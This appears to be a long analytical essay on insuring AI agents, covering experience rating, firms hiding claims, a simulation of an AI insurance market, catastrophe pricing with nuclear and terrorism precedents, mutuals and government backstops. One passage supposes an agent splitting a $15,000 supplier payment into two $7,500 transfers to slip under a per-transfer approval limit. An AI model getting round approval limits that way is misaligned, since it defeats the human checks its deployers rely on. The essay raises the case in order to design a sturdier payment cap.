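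Deaths are better evidence because employers can rarely hide them. Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins studied Ontario's forestry and construction industries, which moved to experience rating in 1984, and found that death rates fell. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990) that American workplace death rates would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation. Their estimate covers the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting premiums to each employer's claims.

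A 2007 systematic review led by Emile Tompa found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that penalizing employers after inspections does too. Premiums therefore seem to help, but they may be less effective than inspections followed by fines.

Employers can also lower their premiums by reporting fewer injuries. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and found that experience rating led the firms to spend more on safety and to manage claims more aggressively, for instance by contesting them. In 2009 the U.S. Government Accountability Office reported that more than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed had faced pressure to provide too little treatment to hide or play down an injury. The survey concerned official injury records, not insurance claims, but the agency listed avoiding higher workers' compensation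 costs among employers' reasons for underreporting.

The airline would be similarly tempted to hide claims. Suppose its refund agent causes the expected 12 claims in a year, and the airline pays six of them itself, at $2,500 each, without telling the insurer. That costs it $15,000. If the insurer gives the airline's record a credibility factor (Z) of 0.75, its estimate of expected losses falls by 37.5 percent, and a proportional cut in the $44,000 premium saves the airline $16,500. Hiding the claims therefore gains the airline $1,500. It would gain much more if the better record also earned the agent permission to pay larger refunds, and the insurer would then be giving the agent more autonomy because it hadn't heard about the agent's errors.

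An injured worker knows about the injury and may insist on filing a claim, but a customer who was refunded too much has an incentive not to report it. Insurers could therefore base autonomy decisions on payment logs and audits instead of claims. They could also make prompt reporting a condition of keeping an autonomy grant, so that a company caught hiding an error would lose more than it had saved.

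Motor insurance suggests that people may behave more safely when insurers measure their behavior directly. In telematics programs, a device or phone app records how a customer drives, and the insurer sets the discount accordingly. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) found that participants in one American program braked hard 21 percent less often on average after six months, but did not drive fewer miles. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) compared claims during and after monitoring in another program and estimated that drivers were about 30 percent safer while they were monitored.

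These programs are voluntary, and people who expect to score well are more likely to join. The second study suggests that much of the improvement fades when monitoring ends. If an insurer checked an airline's review process once a year, reviewers might be more careful than usual that week. Continuous data from the payment system would be more reliable, and the airline's software already records every approval.

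### When the premium is too small to matter

The size of the premium increase relative to the savings matters as much as how responsive companies are to premiums. In the earlier example, expected claims rose from six a year to 60 when the airline's staff stopped checking refunds. The extra 54 claims add $135,000 to expected losses and about $200,000 to the premium. Reviewing all three million refunds at $2 each costs $6 million, so the airline would still save money by dropping the reviews if the premium increase were nearly 30 times as large.

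That is the right decision under the rule, but any sensible manager would reach it without an insurer. The unreviewed transfer is similarly clear in the other direction. The premium makes the most difference when the expected loss is close to the cost of review and the insurer knows more about the error rate than the deployer does. For instance, a company might guess that unreviewed contract changes cost it $1 each on average. If insurers had seen enough such changes to know that the real figure was $4, the company would learn from their price that it should keep its reviewers.

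A premium can also matter when managers worry about liability more than the expected loss justifies. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption over concerns about errors. According to PYMNTS, Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, which sells insurance against such liability, also said that liability had held back AI use at larger companies. If the fear is excessive, insurance would lead companies to give agents more autonomy, which would be an improvement under the rule.

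Insurance could also lead them to grant too much autonomy, a form of moral hazard that Xu and colleagues list among the ways an insurance contract can fail. The charge for autonomy can prevent this only if the insurer adjusts it as soon as the permissions change. If the airline raised its refund cap in February and the insurer found out at the January renewal, the airline would have paid the old premium for eleven months. Insurers could require the airline to report any new autonomy grant before it takes effect, as policyholders commonly do when they add a building or a vehicle.

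### Simulating a market with AI insurance

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study how insurance affects AI adoption. The researchers created 300 fictional firms in 11 industries and had the language model Qwen3-8B make each firm's decisions. Over 300 simulated days, the firms could buy AI services from four vendors and, in one version of the market, insurance from four private insurers and a backstop facility. To generate realistic failures, the researchers had an AI agent carry out more than 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and converted its mistakes into financial losses. They ran each version of the market three times.

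| Average of three runs | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Index of total capital | 101.85 | 103.86 |
| Losses left with firms that insurance could have covered | $4.64 million | $3.08 million |

Insurance mainly sped up adoption. Averaged over the whole simulation, the share of firms using AI was about 28 percentage points higher with insurance, which was three times the gap at the end. Insurers also profited, collecting $7.80 million in premiums and paying $4.70 million in claims.

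The simulated firms were also very sensitive to price. When they compared quotes from several insurers, they chose 51 percent of those at or below the median premium and only 3 percent of those above it. If real companies behaved this way, a surcharge for autonomy could have a strong effect, although it might just send them to a cheaper insurer.

The results are weak evidence about real companies. There were only three runs, and the final difference in adoption ranged from 6 to 13 percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The bankruptcy counts are also small, at 13 firms across three runs without insurance and 4 with it. A language model playing a finance director may also follow textbook economics more closely than a real finance director would.

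Some of the effect was built into the design. Each firm had a memory of past losses that influenced its later decisions. Yuan and colleagues programmed uninsured losses to strengthen that memory and paid claims to weaken it, so insured firms were bound to be less discouraged by failures. The researchers also held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, which removes two of the main problems in real insurance.

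More importantly for the autonomy rule, the simulated firms decided whether to use AI and whether to insure it, but not which actions needed approval. The simulation suggests that insurance could lead more companies to use AI, but it doesn't test whether a higher premium would lead any of them to require human approval.

The usefulness of review also depends partly on how much the insurer charges for extreme losses, which is the part of the premium it knows least about. Xu and colleagues estimated what share of deployments would be worth insuring, meaning that the value to the buyer exceeded the expected claims, administration and cost of capital. In their simulated portfolio, with a heavy charge for extreme losses, the best controls raised the share from 51.5 percent to 67.5 percent. With no such charge, controls reduced it from 100 percent to 91.6 percent, because they added more cost than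 they saved. On the real coding logs, controls made almost no difference even with the heavy charge, with 83.6 percent of deployments worth insuring without them and 83.9 percent with them.

### Does any insurer price autonomy today?

No insurer appears to have published a rate that rises with an agent's autonomy, or a policy that sets out which actions a person must approve. Some may use such terms privately, since underwriters often negotiate commercial policies individually and neither side has much reason to publish them.

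Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion, says insurers are starting to distinguish AI under meaningful human supervision from systems that act with little or no intervention, though it names no insurer that has done so. It predicts that this distinction will become a defining feature of cyber underwriting, and that companies with poor oversight may face exclusions, restricted cover or much higher premiums.

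In November 2026 the broker Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to underwrite and price differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). That is a prediction. Trout and colleagues' underwriting questions are recommendations, as is Zhu's view that autonomy should be a first-order rating variable.

Existing policies may already penalize autonomy through weaker cover rather than higher premiums. In the hypothetical case of the AI medical scribe, the insurer could dispute the claim because no doctor had read the note. A clinic that removes the doctor's check might pay the same premium but be less likely to have its claims paid. This discourages autonomy only if the clinic realizes it before it has a claim.

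Insurers will probably make human approval a condition of cover before they set premiums by how much an agent may do without it, because a condition requires less data. An insurer that can't estimate the error rate of unreviewed transfers can still require a named employee to approve every transfer above $10,000. The drawback is that one missed approval could leave the company without cover for a $1 million loss, whereas a surcharge for unreviewed transfers would only have raised its premium.

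The wording would also have to account for how agents behave. An agent that needs to pay a supplier $15,000 might send two payments of $7,500 because that was the quickest way to finish the task, without intending to evade the rule. A daily limit on total payments to each supplier, enforced by the payment system, would be harder to get around than a limit on each transfer.

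## Whether experience rating misprices rare systemic failures

A clean claims record can lead an insurer to undercharge for catastrophes, because decades may pass before one happens. Even an insurer that knows the risk exactly can charge too little if others will bear most of the harm. Better evidence would help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for higher coverage limits, different liability rules or public money.

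### A discount on the wrong risk

The agent that completed 50 exposure units (50 million actions) without a claim earned a one-third cut in its expected losses. That calculation covered only routine claims, which average 0.02 per unit in its class. Suppose each routine claim costs $50,000, and such agents also cause a $50 million loss about once in 10,000 units. An actuary could model the rate of these catastrophes with a Gamma(2, 20,000) prior, whose mean is 2 ÷ 20,000. The table shows the expected cost per unit.

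| | Before any record | After 50 clean units | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 2 ÷ 100 × $50,000 = $1,000 | 2 ÷ 150 × $50,000 = $666.67 | 33% |
| Catastrophes | 2 ÷ 20,000 × $50 million = $5,000 | 2 ÷ 20,050 × $50 million = $4,987.53 | 0.25% |
| **Total** | **$6,000** | **$5,654.20** | **5.8%** |

An insurer that took a third off the whole price would charge $4,000 per million actions, which is $1,654 too little. The agent would need 10,000 clean units to earn a third off the catastrophe charge, which would take more than 3,300 years at the airline's pace of three million actions a year.

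After a catastrophe, the insurer would make the opposite mistake and charge too much. If the agent had caused one $50 million loss in its 50 units, its own record would average $1 million per unit, and giving that record a one-third weight would raise the price to about $337,000. Pricing the two kinds of loss separately would give about $8,150. Workers' compensation plans avoid this overreaction by capping large claims, but an insurer that copies them still has to decide whether an agent with few small claims should get a discount on the cost of large ones.

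The answer depends on whether the same weaknesses cause both routine errors and catastrophes. If loose permissions made refund errors and catastrophes more likely in the same proportion, a clean routine record would be good evidence about both, and $4,000 would be about right. If half of the catastrophe cost rose and fell with routine errors, the right price would be about $4,830. No published data on agents settles this. The link is probably weak for a defect in a provider's model, since careful and careless airlines would receive the same faulty update.

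### Ten quiet years

The portfolio of 1,000 policies that depend on one model has the same problem on a larger scale. Each year, the model has a 1 percent chance of a defect that costs the insurer $300 million. The chance of ten years without such a defect is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Over such a decade, the insurer's claims would average $7.1 million a year, 29 percent below the true long-run cost of $10 million.

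Most of the remaining decades contain exactly one defect year, and their claims average about $36 million a year. A ten-year average would therefore be either well below the true cost or more than three times as high.

A bigger portfolio would not give the insurer a better estimate of the yearly rate of defects in the shared model. Even with 100,000 policies and billions of agent actions, it would have only ten years of data on whether that model failed. If the insurer started with a Gamma(2, 200) prior for the rate, ten clean years would lower its estimate from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. By the rule of three, it would need 300 clean years to bring the 95 percent upper confidence limit down to 1 percent.

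An insurer that concluded from a quiet decade that no such defect existed would underestimate the premium by more than it underestimated the claims. Full cover for this portfolio costs $39,000 per policy before expenses, but the insurer would charge $7,900, the price of a policy that excludes the defect. It could take customers from more careful competitors for years and then face a bill equal to about 42 years of ordinary claims.

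### Harm that the insurer never pays for

Suppose the insurer knows every probability exactly. The agent that sends bank transfers makes a $1 million error once in 100,000 transfers, so the expected loss is $10 per transfer, and a $2 review is worth its cost. If the policy limit is $100,000, the insurer's expected cost is $1 per transfer. A company that compared a $1 premium with a $2 review would let the agent work alone.

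The rule for granting autonomy guards against this by counting uninsured risk as well as the premium. A company that would bear the other $900,000 itself should add $9 per transfer and keep its reviewer. But a small payroll firm that moves its clients' money may have only $50,000 of its own. It can't lose more than that, so the uninsured risk costs it $0.50 per transfer instead of $9. Its total, including the premium, is $1.50, so it saves money by dropping the review. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it doesn't have the money to pay the damages a court could award.

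*Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) sets out the same arithmetic for Canadian nuclear plants, whose operators owed at most $75 million for an accident. The operator's expected liability is:

the sum, over every size of accident, of probability × min(damage, $75 million)

Because the insurer's payout is capped, an accident that does $75 billion of damage adds no more to the expected payout than an equally likely accident that does $75 million. In 1995 an operator paid $125,000 a year to insure a reactor at Darlington, Ontario. Even if that price matched the expected payout, it would not reflect how much damage an accident might do beyond the cap.

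An exclusion has a stronger effect than a limit because it takes the harm out of the premium altogether. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that American insurers already regulate AI this way, by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards for it.

An insurer that underprices a catastrophe may be unable to pay all the losses it insured. Its insolvency then caps payouts as a policy limit would, though nobody agreed to the cap. If the insurer that charged $7,900 had $20 million available in a defect year, it would pay less than seven cents of each dollar it owed.

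No one is ever held legally liable for some kinds of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that liability insurance depends on liability law, which works poorly for harm that is spread thinly, emerges slowly or has no clear cause. Its example is the decline of American newsrooms, where it is hard to say who should be sued. Cristian Trout was the lead author of the AIUC report and now works at AIUC, but AIUC did not fund this study.

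### Did nuclear insurers get the odds right?

One defence of insurers is that they can base a catastrophe charge on engineering, scenarios and judgment instead of their own claims, as nuclear insurers did from the start. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, considers nuclear power a success for this approach and calls the insurers' pricing "remarkably accurate". By his account, their premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), while the U.S. government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated one in 20,000. He cites a 1992 study of past events as evidence that the insurers were closer.

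Trout takes the 1-in-400 figure from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a 1981 report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues. The report mainly concerned how to guarantee the money for dismantling old power plants. Analysts inferred the figure from the premiums insurers charged, rather than taking it from a forecast that insurers published.

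Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, shows how this kind of inference works. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner, estimated the risk of an accident for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Insurers charged $1,000 for each additional $1 million of cover at the top of their range. Denenberg assumed that 42 percent of this went on expenses, which left $580 for claims:

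$580 ÷ $1 million = 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year

Six years later, a reactor at the same plant partly melted down. Claims from the public settled for $25 million. Wood calculated that the premiums implied odds of 1 in 1,060 for an accident of that size. American reactors had by then operated for about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimate was off by a factor of two. The *Reactor Safety Study* implied one such accident in 33,000 reactor-years, which was off by a factor of 66.

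The weak point in the inference is that the $1,000 may have been a minimum charge for capital, with little relation to the odds of an accident. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less. Wood acknowledges that the inference assumes insurers earned no excess profit and charged nothing for bearing risk.

Other analysts got very different odds from premiums. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated that an average premium of $800,000 implied a 0.9 percent chance (about 1 in 110) per reactor-year of an accident with substantial harm to the public. That was at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. They concluded that insurers saw much more danger than the regulator did, or had very high costs, or both. These calculations concern different years and kinds of accident, so they need not agree, but each depends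 heavily on the analyst's assumptions about expenses and the cost of an accident.

Accident records can't show which estimate was best. With one accident in 500 reactor-years, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years to 1 in 90. Every estimate from premiums falls inside that interval, and the government's estimate is at the edge. Three Mile Island was therefore good evidence against the *Reactor Safety Study*, but it does little to distinguish among the estimates from premiums.

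The later record seems to count against the insurers' estimate. About 100 American reactors have run for more than forty years since then without another accident on that scale, while odds of 1 in 400 per reactor-year would imply about ten. Trout would explain this by saying that plants became much safer, with serious safety incidents falling by more than a factor of ten. That is plausible, but it means the insurers' estimate can be tested only against the early years.

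The official estimates are better support for the insurers, because they moved toward the insurers' own. In 1957 the government's experts put the chance of a severe accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, although officials admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The 1975 study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000, and by the mid-1980s the NRC had raised this to about 1 in 3,300.

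One reason for the official optimism is that the *Reactor Safety Study* listed the ways an accident could start and multiplied probabilities along each path. Wood notes that any path the analysts left out would make the total too low. An insurer that builds its charge for AI catastrophes from a list of scenarios could set the charge too low for the same reason.

Nuclear insurers may have priced their share of the risk sensibly, but that share was small. In 1973 they offered at most $95 million of cover and refused to sell more at any price, while the *Reactor Safety Study* considered accidents with $14 billion of property damage. Trout acknowledges that policy limits protect the insurers from a catastrophic loss, and that the maximum cover has not grown much since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. The nuclear case is therefore some evidence that insurers can price a danger without a long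 claims record, but not that their premiums reflect all the harm an accident could cause.

### Terrorism cover before and after 9/11

Terrorism insurance was a much clearer failure. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Banks often required borrowers to carry this insurance, so its disappearance held up construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government stepped in.

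Trout explains the contrast by saying that insurers price catastrophes competently when they recognize the danger, even if its probability is very uncertain, and fail when they have not considered it. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, life insurers, which model epidemics and hold capital against them, came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many also thought their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them.

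However, it is easy to decide after a disaster which dangers insurers had recognized. Terrorists had already caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and American insurers barely reacted. They knew about terrorism and had claims to study, but those claims did not indicate that a $32.5 billion loss was possible. Trout also attributes cyber insurers' high losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which excuses the main failure in their record. The evidence supports the narrower claim that insurers do better once they name a danger and charge for it.

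By that standard, AI looks more like terrorism before 2001 than like nuclear power. Insurers know that a shared model failure is possible, but most of their exposure is in policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would retreat in a similar way after an AI catastrophe, adding exclusions all at once, and that companies would stop using agents because they couldn't insure them.

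Insurers learned from the September 11 attacks in 2001. Specialist firms now sell models of terrorism risk, and underwriters treat the results as very uncertain but better than nothing.

### Remedies when catastrophes are missing from the record

The simplest remedy is to price catastrophes separately. The insurer would apply the experience modifier only to the $1,000 for routine claims and set the $5,000 catastrophe charge from scenarios, tests and inspections. An airline could lower that charge by putting a hard cap on payments, but not by going another year without a claim. Nuclear insurers did roughly this, adjusting each reactor's premium with a rating based on features such as the soundness of its containment and its record with regulators. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings tend to agree with those of the regulator and the industry's own safety body, but that agreement doesn't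 show that any of the ratings predict accidents.

The $5,000 would still be largely a guess. If the true rate were once in 2,000 units, the charge should be $25,000. A competitor could also guess lower and win the business, a danger the nuclear pool didn't face. If insurers had to report the catastrophe charge separately to regulators, the regulators could at least see which insurers had cut it.

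An insurer that is unsure how much to charge can also use refunds. The American nuclear pool returned part of each year's premiums after ten years if the industry's losses had been low, and in 1983 it gave back 37 percent of what it had collected in 1973. An AI insurer could likewise charge cautiously and return the excess later, but it would have to be careful about what it counted as excess. In the 1,000-policy example, nine decades in ten are free of defects. An insurer that returned its catastrophe premiums after each of those decades would have nothing saved for the year when a defect occurred.

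Near misses can provide evidence sooner. Suppose one near miss in 500 turns into a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen once in 10,000 units, near misses happen once in 20, so an average agent should have two or three in 50 units. With a Gamma(2, 40) prior for near misses, the estimated near-miss rate for an agent that had none would fall from 2 ÷ 40 to 2 ÷ 90, and its catastrophe charge would fall from $5,000 to about $2,220. An agent with five would pay about $7,780. Going the same period without a catastrophe lowered the charge by only $12.

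The ratio of one in 500 is difficult to establish. If the true figure were one in 100, the charge should be five times as high, and insurers could discover the error only from catastrophes. Companies also have reasons to hide near misses. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. They also suggest that governments change the rules on what companies must hand over in court, so that companies are not worse off for investigating failures honestly.

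For defects that many companies share, the most useful near misses happen at the model provider, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update. An insurer could count such withdrawals and estimate what each might have cost if agents had been moving money at the time. It would learn more about a year when a shared defect causes losses than it could from a decade of refund claims.

### Making somebody pay for the rest

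Insurers usually protect themselves with limits and exclusions, which increase the unpaid harm. Governments could instead make companies buy more cover. In the bank transfer example, a required limit of $200,000 would raise the insurer's expected cost to $2, the same as the cost of review. With any higher limit, the premium alone would give even the firm with almost no money of its own enough reason to keep the reviewer. A mandate can therefore correct a decision without covering the whole loss, although a client who lost $1 million would still be $800,000 short.

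Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced models. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, even if they had not been negligent, up to a cap set by law. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. In later work, he warns against a broad mandate with low limits. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because a captive is not independent enough to act as a check on its parent.

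A mandate works only if insurers are willing to sell the coverage. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough coverage, even for losses far smaller than the catastrophes that experts describe. A mandate also doesn't improve anyone's estimate of the risk, so the first premiums would be as speculative as those for voluntary coverage.

His preferred seller is an industry mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. The model providers would insure one another, giving each a reason to watch the others. The nuclear industry has a mutual and a safety institute that the mutual's members must join. In one case, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC and forced out the chief executive.

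How a mutual's members share the cost of an accident can affect how quickly they invest in safety. Dubin and Rothwell modeled a nuclear scheme in which all reactor owners pay after an accident at any plant. With assessments of $65 million per reactor, owners took 3.58 years to install a new safety system if everyone paid the same, but 1.65 years if installing it cut their share by 30 percent. With assessments of $5 million, the discount sped up installation by only about two months. These results come from a model of profit-maximizing companies, not from observed behavior, but they suggest that a mutual needs both large assessments and prices that reflect each member's risk.

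Three providers would dominate an AI mutual, and each would have a strong voice in judging the other two. A catastrophe that destroyed confidence in AI could leave all of them short of money just as the mutual asked them to pay.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, whose money sits in a trust from the start, so it can't disappear in a crisis. The bonds are expensive for that reason, and provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Some researchers hope bond prices would also show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. But investors know much less about frontier models than the developers do, and Trout and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to assess the risk before issuing the bond.

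Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the AIUC report, proposes a way to deal with harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Courts would add punitive damages to smaller cases that come from the same kind of risk. For example, if one uninsurable $10 billion disaster were expected for every 1,000 smaller accidents, each smaller accident would carry an extra $10 million in damages. The developer would pay for the disaster in advance, through cases that courts can hear. If its insurance policy covered punitive damages, its premium would rise too.

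Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also doubts that courts could find suitable lesser accidents or estimate the ratio consistently, and expects some developers to spend the money on lawyers instead of safety. The ratio is a serious problem. If a jury put it at one disaster per 100 accidents, the extra damages would be $100 million. But Trout's objection applies to almost any attempt to charge for an unprecedented disaster, and Weil's method at least starts from an accident that has happened.

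### What the state promises under Price-Anderson

Governments can also act as the insurer of last resort. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law. Trout and colleagues describe it as having three layers of coverage: about $500 million from private insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry and the rest from the government. The official sources differ on the industry and government layers.

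| | 1957 | 1987 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million per site |
| Payments by all reactor owners after an accident | None | About $500 million | About $15 billion |
| Fixed government layer | $500 million | None | None |
| Total | $560 million | About $660 million | Over $16 billion |

The NRC currently counts 95 reactors in the scheme. After a serious accident, the industry would owe up to $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent. Together with the private layer, described in the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, these payments would total about $16.3 billion. If the money runs out, Congress must consider whether more relief is needed, but the law doesn't promise any. The industry's payments have replaced the original government layer.

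No accident has tested those payments. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all of it from the private layer, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-666* includes a statement asking how to ensure that companies would have the money when the payments came due after an accident. The total may also be far too small. According to a Cato Institute article written when it stood at $9.5 billion, credible estimates of the damage from a serious accident ran into the hundreds of billions.

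A backstop can compensate victims without making anyone more careful. If the government paid the $900,000 above the limit on a mistaken bank transfer, the client would be fully compensated, but the firm would still compare a $1 premium with a $2 review. To change that decision, the government would have to charge the firm for the risk it was covering. Past schemes have done this badly. The fee for the government's nuclear cover depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so safer operation earned no discount. The federal terrorism program is a plain subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has made companies less careful.

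Trout's alternative is a government fee on each large training run, based on a survey of how likely experts think various disasters are. The experts would include developers, who have a reason to play down the risk. The survey would encourage honesty by paying more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, each person does best by telling the truth as long as enough of the others do. Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents were independent, and a developer's answers could be ignored when its own fee is set.

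Such a fee could include harm above every policy limit, but the experts would have no more catastrophes to study than insurers do. Trout also accepts that the government couldn't pay in an existential disaster either. Nobody would be left to claim on the cover, though the fee could still discourage developers from taking the risk.
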